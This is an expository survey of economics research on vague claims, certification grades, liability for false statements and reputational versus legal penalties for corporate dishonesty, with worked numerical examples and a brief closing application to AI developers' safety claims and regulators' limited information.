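Exact scores are more informative than a simple pass mark if applying costs less than about 31, because more sellers then accept exact grading. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying is voluntary and costly, the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or honors, rather than exact grading alone.

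The certifier counts only accuracy, not what sellers spend to achieve it. In the example, average spending per seller rises from 8 with exact scores to 24 with honors. Whether the extra information is worth the extra spending depends on what buyers do with it.

A certifier that can compel sellers to take part does not need to attract them with coarse grades. Real labels fit this prediction. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and other differences between public and private labels could contribute to the pattern.

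### Vague answers in place of lies

Serra-Garcia and colleagues tested whether people use vagueness to avoid lying. They had 96 participants at Tilburg University play 21 rounds of a two-person game about contributing to a common project. In each round, one player, the leader, learned whether the project's value was 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and decided whether to contribute. The follower saw that decision before making their own.

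At a value of 0.75, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. If only one contributed, that player earned 30 and the other 100. A selfish follower who knew the value was 0.75 would therefore keep the money, but one who thought 0.75 and 1.5 equally likely would earn more on average by contributing. This gave the leader a reason to hide the middle value.

A third of the participants played without messages. In another third, the leader also had to send a message naming a single value, which did not have to be the true one. In the remaining third, the leader could name several values or leave the message blank. The table shows what leaders said when the true value was 0.75.

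| Leader's message | Exact messages only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "0.75" | 28% | 28% |
| "1.5" | 63% | 28% |
| "0" | 8% | 4% |
| "0.75 or 1.5" | | 12% |
| Blank | | 18% |
| Other vague messages | | 10% |

Players told the exact truth equally often in both versions, so the vague messages mostly replaced lies. This is consistent with a moderate dislike of lying. But people may lie more readily in this game than in a sale, because hiding the middle value helped the two players cooperate.

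Followers should have inferred from a vague message that the value was probably not 1.5, because leaders usually said so when it was. Contributing leaders said "0.75 or 1.5" in 15 rounds, and the value was 1.5 in only two of them. Followers who understood this would have kept their money, but 71 percent contributed after that message, compared with 79 percent after a blank one and 87 percent after "1.5". The differences were not statistically significant. Followers could also see that the leader had contributed, and may have relied on that instead of the message. Joint earnings were between 86 and 88 percent of the maximum in all three versions.

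### Ranges in the laboratory

Unlike the leaders in Tilburg, senders in an experiment by Deversi and colleagues could not lie. The 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds of a game like the one Jin and colleagues used to study silence, with secret numbers from 0 to 5. For about half the participants, the sender could disclose any range containing the number, while for the rest, the sender could only give the exact number or stay silent.

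Senders with a 3 most often said "3 to 5", and those with a 4 said "4 to 5", as the theory predicts. Senders with a 2 mostly stayed silent at first but switched to "2 to 5" after five rounds. When senders gave a range or stayed silent, receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the midpoint, which suggests two kinds of receiver. The average guess was about a quarter of the way up the range, while the average true number was only 13 percent of the way up.

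When senders followed their best strategy, receivers guessed 3.40 on average if ranges were available and 2.87 if they were not. Vagueness helped these senders because they started the range at their own number, even though far fewer than two thirds of receivers consistently chose the midpoint.

Requiring exact numbers reduced the average error of naive receivers by about a quarter of a point. Across all receivers, the improvement was only 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from chance. It rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant when the researchers kept only the 70 percent of rounds in which senders followed the theory. They chose this restriction after seeing that a few senders had made costly mistakes, such as hiding a 5. The restricted estimate may still be the better guide to professional sellers, who have more experience and more at stake.

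Everyone learned the true number after each round, and receivers improved. In the version with ranges, their average guess fell from 32 percent of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19 percent in the last five, which was still too high.

Some organizations already require precision. Germany's main consumer testing body, Stiftung Warentest, gives each product a number and a verbal grade such as "very good", and forbids companies to advertise the grade without the number. Deversi and colleagues think such a rule may be easier to enforce than a duty to disclose, because a regulator can see a vague claim but can't easily tell whether a silent firm has information. They also warn that a precise claim can mislead buyers when the seller is uncertain. A seller whose test shows only that a heater's quality is between 50 and 70 would have to advertise a single number, and buyers might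 trust it too much.

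## How liability for false statements makes statements less precise

In the models of vague statements so far, sellers gain from imprecision because of how buyers respond to it. A penalty for false statements gives sellers another reason to be vague. "At least 40" is less likely to turn out false than "at least 60", so a seller that isn't sure of its own test result is less likely to be penalized if it claims less.

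Sellers can respond to the risk of liability by shading or coarsening their statements. A seller that shades states a more cautious figure than its best estimate, but different estimates still lead to different statements, so a buyer who understands the seller's incentives can correct for the shading. When sellers coarsen, those with different estimates say the same thing, and nobody can work out from the statement which estimate a seller holds.

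### Caution that buyers can correct for

Suppose a test puts a heater's quality at 60, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10. The seller states a floor *m*, promising that the quality is at least *m*. Buyers pay one point more for each extra point in the floor, and the seller pays a fine *F* if the true quality turns out to be lower. Apart from a constant, the seller expects to receive

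*m* − *F* × Φ((*m* − 60)/10),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With a fine of 100, the best floor is about 43. At that level, one more point adds 1 to the price and one percentage point to the chance of paying 100, so the seller gains nothing by moving. With a fine of 1,000, the best floor is about 33.

Multiplying the fine by ten therefore lowers the floor by only about 10 points. The chance that the floor proves false falls from 5 percent to a third of one percent, and the average fine falls from 4.8 to 3.3.

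A buyer who knows the fine and the test's error can do the same calculation. The buyer adds 17 to the stated floor under the smaller fine, or 27 under the larger one, and recovers the estimate of 60. In Kartik's model, by contrast, buyers subtract the exaggeration they expect. This inference from the stated floor assumes that buyers would ignore a wild claim. Otherwise, a seller with a very poor heater might claim 100 and accept the smaller fine.

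The correction stops working near the bottom of the scale, where sellers have no room to shade, so they bunch at zero. It also fails if buyers don't know how accurate the test was. When the fine is 100, a seller whose test has an error of only 5 shades by about 10 points. A floor of 43 could therefore come from an estimate of 60 with the larger error or 54 with the smaller one. Publishing the error with the floor would solve this second problem, if buyers could trust the published error.

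### Why some speakers can be believed only in ranges

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of coarsening in 1982, for cheap talk between parties whose interests partly coincide. In an example from Jiang, a regional manager knows how much the company should invest in a project, but head office decides the amount. Head office wants to invest the right amount, and the manager wants a little more.

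Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the manager always wants 5 more than that. Exact reports can't be an equilibrium. If head office believed them, the manager would add 5 to every figure, and if head office subtracted 5, the manager would add 10. But the manager can still credibly say which of three ranges the right amount is in:

| Right amount | What head office invests |
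|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

A manager whose project deserves an investment of 13.3 wants 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30, so the manager is indifferent between the lowest and middle investments. Managers whose projects deserve less prefer 6.7, and those whose projects deserve a little more prefer 30. At 46.7, a manager is similarly indifferent between the middle investment and the highest. No manager gains by naming the wrong range, because the next range up would bring too much money.

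The indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 20 points. A fourth range would not fit, because the upper three would have to be more than 20, 40 and 60 points long. Up to seven ranges fit with a bias of 1, but the manager can convey nothing with a bias of 25 or more. Three ranges reduce head office's average squared error from 833 under silence to 159, compared with zero if the manager reported the exact value.

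### When damages depend on the price

Heater sellers normally can't use even these ranges, because they all want the highest possible price. Damages can change what they want. Suppose a seller's estimate again has an error of 10, and the seller pays an average of *L* points in damages for each point by which a buyer turns out to have overpaid. Suppose also that the damages go to the state, so that there is no insurance effect.

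Raising the price by one point earns the seller 1 more but costs *L* if the buyer has overpaid. The seller therefore wants the price at which the chance of overpayment is 1/*L*.

| Cost per point overpaid | Price the seller wants | News it can convey more precisely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | as high as possible | none |
| 1.25 | 8 above its estimate | bad news |
| 2 | its estimate | all news, exactly |
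| 4 | 7 below its estimate | good news |
| 10 | 13 below its estimate | good news |

At a cost of 2, the seller wants buyers to pay what it thinks the heater is worth, so it can tell them its estimate. At a lower cost, it wants them to pay more than its estimate, just as the regional manager wants more than the right amount, and the ranges get longer toward the top of the scale. At a higher cost, it wants them to pay less than its estimate, and the ranges get longer toward the bottom. In Crawford and Sobel's example, a manager who wanted 5 less than the right amount would divide the scale at 53 and 87.

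Buyers can't correct for this caution as they could for a stated floor. The fine for a false floor depends on the seller's words, so buyers can add 17 points without making a fine more likely. Here the seller's costs depend on the price. If buyers added 7 points to every statement, the price would again be higher than the seller wanted, and the seller would state a still lower figure. A penalty tied to the wording therefore tends to make sellers shade their figures down, while one tied to the price can make their statements less precise.

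*Shareholder Litigation and the Information Content of Management Voluntary Disclosure* (Ma, 2020) studies damages of the second kind, which are based on what shareholders lose by buying at an inflated price. Managers in the model reveal only a range, never exactly what they know, and beyond a certain level, harsher liability makes their statements less precise. They report good news more precisely than bad news when liability is high, and less precisely when it is low. The thesis version, Ma (2016), describes the whole path, in which precision first rises with liability and then falls. The heater example follows the same path, except that its sellers can be exact at one level of liability.

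A 2006 model of managers' earnings forecasts also links litigation to forecasts given as ranges. As in Schantl and Wagenhofer's model, litigation brings the manager a personal cost, and investors share any damages with their lawyers. The manager and the investors generally want different prices, so the manager forecasts a range. If the manager's fear of litigation and the investors' insurance balance so that the manager and investors want the same price, the manager gives a single figure. The manager generally still gives a range when investors don't know exactly what the manager wants, though under restrictive conditions the manager may instead give a biased forecast.

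It is hard to tell from forecasts alone which side of the peak a real market is on. Some research finds that managers' bad-news forecasts are more accurate than their good-news ones, which in Ma's model would point to low liability. But Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts*, get a similar pattern in a model without liability. In it, a manager can prove a figure, such as growth in market share, but not how long the growth will last. The manager publishes a poor figure only if what can't be proved is good, so a poor figure leaves investors with less to guess.

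Managers may also give ranges for reasons other than liability. Jiang describes a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. The manager in this model also gives ranges, because inflating a figure for investors would attract competitors.

### Noise that weakens the authority's case

In *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018) consider a seller whose advice can be both exaggerated and unclear. Bias is the average exaggeration, and noise is how widely buyers' impressions vary around that average, for instance because the seller never explains what "low risk" means.

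Buyers discover the truth by using the product, and some complain. The authority then samples them, measures how far each buyer's impression was from the truth, and averages the differences. It presumes the seller is innocent and imposes a fine only if the average is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The fine equals the estimated bias. The law doesn't penalize noise itself, since some of it is unavoidable and some comes from incompetent sales staff.

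If the authority samples *N* buyers, the chance of a finding against the seller is

1 − Φ(*z* − *β*√*N*/*η*),

where *β* is the bias, *η* the noise, and *z* the standard of proof. A *z* of 1.645 means that an honest seller loses 5 percent of the time. The table uses that standard, a bias of 2 and a sample of 25 buyers.

| Noise | Chance of a finding | Average fine after a finding | Expected fine |
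|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 2.6 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 26% | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 15% | 6.9 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 13% | 8.6 | 1.08 |
| 40 | 8% | 16.8 | 1.37 |

More noise makes the same exaggeration harder to prove, but it also raises the fine for a seller who loses, because the fine is based on the estimate and only a very large estimate passes the test. As noise increases, the expected fine therefore falls and then rises, reaching its lowest point at a noise level of *z* × *β* × √*N*, about 16 in this case.

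Bias and noise rise together because the noise level that minimizes the expected fine is proportional to the bias. A seller who exaggerates twice as much needs twice as much noise. Noise doesn't reduce the seller's revenue, so the seller can choose it by considering only the fine. Rational buyers give less weight to unclear advice, but in equilibrium they have already subtracted the bias and pay the average value however clear the advice is. Only credulous buyers, who take the advice at face value, overpay.

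The next table shows the model's solutions for different standards of proof, assuming that one buyer in ten is credulous, the authority samples 25 buyers, and the product's value to buyers has a standard deviation of 20.

| Honest sellers who lose by mistake | Bias | Noise | Weight that rational buyers give the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 12 | 73% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 21 | 48% |
| 1% | 5.4 | 63 | 9% |

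A stricter standard protects honest sellers, but it makes strategic sellers' advice more exaggerated and nearly useless. If a quarter of buyers are credulous, exaggeration goes unchecked under any standard that makes fewer than about 1.5 percent of honest sellers lose by mistake. Sampling four times as many buyers halves the bias but leaves the noise unchanged, because the larger sample makes exaggeration riskier and noise more useful, and in this model the two effects on noise cancel exactly.

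With no fine, and some outside limit on exaggeration, the seller would exaggerate as much as possible and be as clear as possible, to make buyers pay attention. Introducing a fine gives the seller a reason to add noise, but raising an existing fine reduces both the bias and the noise. In this model, vague advice therefore results more from weak proof than from heavy penalties, which is almost the opposite of Ma's result at high levels of liability.

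Raising fines can still hurt honest sellers. An honest seller that explains things badly expects to pay more in fines than a clear one, because its estimated bias is more likely to be large by accident. Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that an authority should accept more of these mistaken fines when more buyers are credulous, and fewer when more sellers are honest. They also cite a 2011 European Commission study in which mystery shoppers visited financial advisers, most of whom stressed that an investment was low-risk but explained the risk only vaguely. That fits the model, though a vague explanation could also reflect poor training.

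### Fines that bring out more claims

A fine for false statements can also make sellers say more. *Regulating Product Communication* (Janssen and Roy, 2019) models two competing firms that each know whether their own product has high or low quality. A firm can pay to advertise high quality, truthfully or not. Buyers can also infer quality from prices, because high quality costs more to produce.

Without fines, nobody believes the advertisements, and firms show their quality through prices alone. A low-quality firm must earn enough at its low price that it doesn't want to imitate a high-quality one. It earns that much only if some buyers choose its product even when a better one is available, which is a loss to society.

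A fine for lying makes claims of high quality more credible, so a high-quality firm can advertise truthfully, cut its price and take customers from its rival. If the fine is low, low-quality firms are still tempted to imitate, so some buyers choose the worse product and society bears the cost of the advertising. Janssen and Roy conclude that low fines are always worse than none. High fines help only if truthful advertising is fairly cheap. Fines intensify price competition and can therefore reduce the profits of both kinds of firm, which may explain why whole industries sometimes oppose such fines.

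In *False advertising*, Rhodes and Wilson remove the difference in production costs, so prices reveal quality less easily. In the equilibrium they study, a low-quality seller always lies when the penalty is small and never lies when it is large. Firms can't make vague claims in either model, since their only choice is whether to claim high quality. The models show that fines need not silence sellers, but they don't show whether sellers would hedge if they could.

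### Does the law charge less for vagueness?

A seller has a legal reason to be vague only if a vague statement carries a lower expected penalty than an exact one. Several US rules create this difference. Courts dismiss lawsuits over puffery, which is praise too general for a reasonable buyer to rely on. The prior substantiation rule for advertising applies to "objective claims", so a seller needs test results to advertise that a heater uses 20 percent less gas, but probably not to call it wonderful.

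It is uncertain which loose words are safe, so a company that chooses one to avoid liability may still end up in court over what it means. *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality* describes a 2019 case in which a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over a pet food labeled "natural", ruling that the label would not mislead a reasonable consumer. But the cereal maker Kashi paid $3.99 million to settle a lawsuit over its labels. The same source mentions a count of more than 425 active food-marketing class actions in federal courts in 2015 and 2016.

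A lawsuit against Goldman Sachs is the clearest example of how making statements more general can reduce a company's liability. Investors claimed that the bank had kept its share price up with general statements about how it handled conflicts of interest. To sue as a group, they invoked a presumption that everyone who buys shares at the market price relies on the statements reflected in that price. According to SCOTUSblog's *Justices send securities class action against Goldman Sachs back to lower court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company can defeat this presumption by showing that its statements were too generic to affect the price.

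The Court was most concerned with cases in which investors claim that a statement kept the price from falling, rather than that it raised the price. If the price later drops after a specific piece of bad news, investors will argue that the earlier statement had been hiding that news. This argument is weaker when the statement is generic and the news is specific. Goodwin's *The Supreme Court Provides Guidance* (2021) quotes the Court's example of a generic statement, "we have faith in our business model", which it contrasted with a specific later correction. A&O Shearman's *US Supreme Court Confirms That the Generic Nature of Alleged Misstatements* explains that the company still has to persuade the court that its statements didn't affect the price. Goldman eventually did so. According to Cooley's *Second Circuit Confirms That Corrective Disclosure Mismatch May Preclude Class Certification*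 (2023), an appeals court decertified the class in August 2023 because the bank's statements were so much more general than the news that corrected them.

Lower liability for vague statements doesn't automatically make them profitable, because the Court's reason for it is that generic statements may not move prices. Suppose an exact claim raises the price by 20 and carries an expected penalty of 15, for a net gain of 5, while a vague claim carries an expected penalty of 2. If the vague claim raises the price by 10, the seller nets 8 and prefers it. If it raises the price by only 4, the seller nets 2 and prefers to be exact. The seller gains from being vague only when this reduces the expected penalty by more than it reduces the price increase. That seems most likely when a court underestimates how strongly investors react to general reassurance.

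The rule for company forecasts is different. Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, private investors can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection covers projections of revenue, income and earnings per share, whether given as a single figure or a range, so a manager who forecasts earnings of exactly $2.13 a share is no more exposed to liability than one who forecasts "between $2 and $2.30".

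This safe harbor rewards warnings and statements about the future, not imprecision. It doesn't cover financial statements or initial public offerings, and it doesn't protect companies from the securities regulator. Jiang suggests that it leaves managers with fairly little penalty for lying about forecasts, which brings forecasts closer to cheap talk. Managers who still forecast in ranges may do so because their interests conflict with investors' or because they are uncertain about next year, more than because they fear being sued over an exact number. Statements of opinion are subject to separate legal tests.

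### What companies write when lawsuits become harder to bring

A 1999 court ruling made it possible to study how legal risk affects the wording of company reports. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decided that investors suing for fraud had to show that a company was "deliberately reckless", while other circuits required only recklessness. Wang (2020), in *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, compared the annual reports of companies based in the Ninth Circuit with those of companies elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling.

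When the risk of lawsuits fell, the Ninth Circuit companies gave more numerical information and less description in words. Their reports became easier to read and matched the companies' performance more closely in tone. Analysts also forecast the companies' earnings more accurately. Because the ruling surprised observers, it provides better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between companies that differ in many other ways. Wang finds no sign that the dot-com boom explains the results, although many of the affected companies were technology firms caught up in it.

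These findings give qualified support to the idea that liability discourages precision. A number isn't always more precise than a sentence, and other researchers found that the same companies manipulated their earnings more after the ruling, so investors may have received figures that were more exact but less honest. Drugov and Troya-Martinez's model would predict the extra manipulation, since the ruling made misconduct harder to prove, but it would also predict vaguer statements, and Wang finds the opposite. In Ma's model, the increased use of numbers would suggest that liability had been above the level at which precision peaks, whereas the greater accuracy of bad-news forecasts suggested that it was below that level. The two kinds of evidence come from different documents and periods, so neither settles the question.

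*Tone Management and Litigation Concerns in CEOs' Early Years* also provides some evidence of shading. It finds that new chief executives use an overly pessimistic tone, apparently because they face a high risk of lawsuits. Their pessimism does not predict the company's later earnings or cash flow. A reader who knew about this habit could discount it, as buyers do with a cautious stated minimum. The habit is weaker at companies that outsiders already know a lot about.

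Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied the cautionary language that companies add to qualify for the safe harbor. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits included more of it, updated it more from year to year and wrote it more readably. The readability finding seems to conflict with Wang's, but Wang measured whole annual reports, and a company might write clear warnings while letting the rest of the report become harder to follow.

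Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies add warnings when their legal risk rises but don't remove them when it falls. This may be why Wang saw no change in the amount of uncertain language after the ruling. Keeping old warnings has almost no downside for a company, but it means investors see similar warnings from companies at high risk and from companies whose risk has passed.

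## Reputation compared with legal liability

A company that expects to stay in business has a reason to be honest even where no law requires it. If buyers or investors catch it lying, they may stop believing it, and the company loses the profit their trust would have brought. Many legal scholars conclude that the law can do less where reputation is strong, but Shapira (2016) disputes this in *Reputation Through Litigation*.

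### Two conditions for honesty

In the earlier condition for honesty, *d* × *F* ≥ *G*, the chance of detection times the fine had to cover the gain from lying. For reputation, the profit that the seller would lose takes the place of the fine. If trust is worth *π* a year, and buyers who discover a lie never trust the seller again, the condition is

*d* × *δπ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*.

The discount factor, *δ*, is the value to the seller today of receiving 1 next year. It is lower for sellers who are impatient or may soon go out of business.

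Suppose a lie earns a seller 10, buyers discover 5 percent of lies, and their trust is worth 40 a year in profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future profits are worth 360 today and the expected loss from a lie is 18, so the seller is honest without any fine. With a discount factor of 0.7, the same profits are worth only 93 and the expected loss is 4.7. Deterring the lie then requires a fine of about 107 for each discovered lie, which adds the missing 5.3 to the expected loss.

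| Discount factor | Value today of future trust | Expected loss from a lie | Fine needed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 760 | 38 | none |
| 0.9 | 360 | 18 | none |
| 0.8 | 160 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 4.7 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 160 |

Reputation alone keeps a seller honest if the seller's discount factor is above about 0.83, assuming buyers never forgive. If buyers eventually return, they must stay away for at least eight years to keep even a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 honest.

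A receiver who depends on the sender may not be able to hold out that long. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a receiver with no other source of information, such as an elected politician advised by a long-serving official. After a lie, both sides may prefer a fresh start to years of silence, and a sender who expects this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that when such fresh starts are possible, the receiver always does worse than the best outcome that repeated dealings could otherwise support. A regulator that learns about an AI model mainly from its developer may be in a similar position.

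### How a sender builds and spends credibility

In many models, buyers don't know whether a seller is honest by nature or an opportunist who tells the truth only when it benefits them. *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers* (Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch, 2016) describes one such model, by Sobel (1985), in which concern for reputation makes the opportunist honest in some situations.

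The size of the stakes helps determine which situations those are. Suppose a heater is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, buyers think the seller has an even chance of being honest, and everyone learns the quality after each sale. The seller makes one small sale and then a final one ten times as large. An opportunist with a worthless heater could gain 100 by lying in the small sale. Buyers would then pay it 500 in the large sale, instead of the 667 they would pay if they thought it might still be honest. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lower price costs the opportunist 150, so it tells the truth in the small sale and lies in the large one. A clean record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of what a sender will do when the stakes are much larger.

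Honest sellers' mistakes make it easier for an opportunist to mislead buyers without being exposed. Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque showed in 1992 that a sender with imperfect information can distort its messages repeatedly without losing its credibility. Suppose 20 percent of an honest seller's claims turn out wrong because its tests are unreliable, while an opportunist misleads buyers often enough to raise that share to 30 percent. If buyers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the seller is honest, one wrong claim lowers that only to 40 percent, and one correct claim raises it to 53 percent.

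Other models are more favorable to reputation. Phillip Stocken found in 2000 that, under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which a manager who deals repeatedly with an investor almost always reports truthfully, even without an audit. In Gropp and colleagues' own model, managers of profitable firms, or of firms that outsiders know little about, can sustain a policy of accurate forecasts because they have the most to lose. Among companies without a credit rating, the more profitable ones published more forward-looking statements, but the researchers only counted the statements and did not check their accuracy.

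A lying cost of the kind in Kartik's model can also sustain a reputation. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) considers a patient sender that alone knows how much it dislikes lying. Suppose 30 percent of products are good and buyers want only those. A seller that always told the truth would sell 30 percent of the time. If buyers think that lying might cost the seller as much as 80 percent of what it gains from a sale, a seller that doesn't mind lying can sell up to 56 percent of the time. It uses up its reputation by lying, rebuilds it by telling the truth, then lies again. In that equilibrium half the products it sells are bad, so its buyers gain nothing on average.

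If buyers think some senders may have such strong scruples that they would never gain by lying, senders with weaker scruples can benefit from imitating them. Those imitators then lie less often, so a sender with no scruples has fewer chances to lie and still pass for a sender with weaker scruples.

These models assume that receivers see the whole record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study sellers with a public score, like those on online marketplaces. Honest admissions of poor quality always count toward the score, but lies count only if someone detects them. If a seller lies about half its bad products and buyers detect 5 percent of lies, its score settles at

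0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5),

or about 95 percent honest. Buyers who take the score at face value therefore trust the seller far too much. If they know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller no longer gains from managing its score, and its best policy is to be always honest or always deceptive. Sellers also lie more when buyers are more afraid of missing a good product.

### Why lawsuits can work better, and what they add to reputation

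In *Reputation and Litigation*, Baker and Choi (2018) compare damages with boycotts as ways to punish a firm that sells heaters to a series of consumers who cannot see how much effort it makes. Even a careful firm sometimes produces a bad heater, so some punishment is unavoidable and its cost matters.

Baker and Choi conclude that damages can be a better sanction than a boycott, even though lawsuits are expensive. Suppose a lawsuit costs 10 to run. Raising damages from 100 to 200 doubles what the firm loses in each case, but the extra 100 goes to the buyer and the lawsuit still costs 10. The total cost of lawsuits rises only because some buyers who would not have sued for 100 will sue for 200. Doubling the firm's loss through a boycott requires buyers to stay away about twice as long, and nobody benefits from the lost sales.

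Reputation and legal liability can also deter lying together. John Evans and Sri Sridhar combined pressure from investors, competitors and shareholder lawsuits in a 2002 model. In the example here, suppose an exaggerated claim would also attract a competitor, costing the seller 3. The gain from lying would fall from 10 to 7, and the fine needed at a discount factor of 0.7 would fall from 107 to 47.

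Shapira argues that reputation depends on the law for its information. Customers may know that a product failed but not whether managers knew about the defect. News organizations prefer stories about famous companies, and companies spend heavily to influence how people interpret bad news. As a result, markets punish some misconduct too much and some too little. A lawsuit can provide what Shapira calls a second opinion, for example by revealing internal emails that show what managers knew and when. These details matter to investors. In a study of plane crashes that Shapira cites, the airline's share price fell only when the press reported that the airline was at fault.

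One objection to proposals to abolish product liability wherever reputation already deters misconduct is that reputation may deter it only because lawsuits help expose lies. Suppose that lawsuits raise the chance that buyers discover a lie from 2 to 5 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seller is honest and pays no damages. Without the lawsuits, its expected loss from lying would fall from 18 to 7.2, and it would lie. Shapira accepts that some lawsuits don't make reputations more accurate, or even make them less accurate, because companies and the press also distort what comes out of court.

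A low detection rate weakens reputation in another way. Fluet and Mungan (2022), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, point out that verdicts carry less information when punishment is unlikely. Suppose half of all sellers lie, and courts never convict an honest one. If courts convict 80 percent of liars, only 17 percent of the sellers without a conviction are liars. If courts convict 5 percent of liars, that share is 49 percent, so a clean record hardly improves a seller's standing and losing it does less harm. A policy of rare checks and very large fines therefore loses some of the deterrence that reputation would provide.

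The size of the legal penalty affects reputation too. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, observes that someone who breaks the law despite a heavy penalty looks worse than someone who risked only a light one. But a heavy penalty also deters people who would otherwise have broken the law and so revealed their inclination to do wrong.

### What accounting fraud costs a company

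Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured the reputational penalty for financial misrepresentation. They collected all 585 US federal enforcement actions for such misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. For the 384 companies with enough data, they added up the unusual share price movements on days when news of the misconduct or the case came out. The average company lost 38 percent of its market value.

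Part of that loss corrects a share price that had been too high, rather than penalizing the company. To estimate this part, the researchers took each company's largest write-off during the enforcement period and converted it to market value using the typical ratio in its industry. They subtracted this estimate, fines and legal settlements from the total loss, and attributed the remainder to reputation.

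| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements of investor lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.5% |
| Correction of the inflated price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |

The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

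By these figures, if a company keeps the inflated dollar unless someone catches it, the chance of detection must be about 25 percent to make fraud unprofitable. With legal penalties alone, it would have to be about 74 percent. The true rate is unknown. There were about 40 percent as many enforcement actions as companies that corrected their accounts, but neither count includes frauds that never came to light.

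A weakness of the estimate is that it counts any loss the researchers failed to subtract as reputational, including the cost of new controls, managers' lost time, and possibly bad news about the business that didn't lead to a write-off. Karpoff and colleagues tested some alternatives and found that even if unreported defense costs equaled all the fines and settlements, the reputational loss would still be more than 6.5 times the legal penalties. The conclusion that reputation matters more than fines therefore seems more reliable than the exact ratio. Shareholders bear this loss, and they may not be the people who decided to lie.

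### When the victims are not customers

US cases often involve years of announcements, which makes it hard to tell what investors are reacting to. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided this problem by using British cases from 2001 to 2011. British regulators then normally announced a case only once, after they had finished it and set the fine, and investors rarely sued. From 341 cases, the researchers selected 40 that involved listed companies, stated the full penalty and had not already leaked. They measured share prices from the day before the announcement to the day after.

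| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The first group includes companies that sold customers unsuitable products or told investors important news too late. The second includes companies that neglected money-laundering checks or manipulated the market. The small gain for the second group was not statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together.

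This is a small sample. When the researchers added back less reliable cases, for a total of 80, the average fall in price was smaller and was no longer significant in one of their two statistical tests. They also cite a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

Environmental cases show the same difference between customers and outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell, but only by about as much as their legal penalties could explain. The asset manager Mirova, in a summary of the study, gives the average fall as 0.62 percent of market value. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and newer cases, and again found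 no significant reputational loss.

This is probably because customers care about how a company will treat them, and a factory's pollution is little evidence of whether its heaters work. In the example at the start of this section, a lie that harms only outsiders would put none of the 40 a year at risk, so the fine would have to be 200 whatever the discount factor. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argue that regulatory penalties should be much higher when the victims are third parties.

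An AI developer's false statement about safety may harm either its customers or third parties. A business that relies on the model has reason to stop buying it if the developer lied about its reliability, but may see no reason to stop if the lie concerned a capability that criminals could use against other people. A major disaster would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a money-laundering lapse, but these studies contain nothing comparable to such a disaster.

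### Rare disasters, limited assets and races

Reputation works best when receivers soon find out whether a claim was true. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) finds that a sender's long-run success with a method of persuasion can depend on whether the receiver's action reveals the truth. A regulator that rejects an AI model never learns whether it would have been safe. Approving the model also reveals little if the harm is rare. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the regulator should still think there is a 47.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

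When the disaster comes, the sender may be unable to pay for it. A company with future profits worth 360 and no other assets loses 360 whether the harm is 1,000 or 1,000,000. Once the harm exceeds 360, neither customers nor courts can give the company a stronger reason to be careful.

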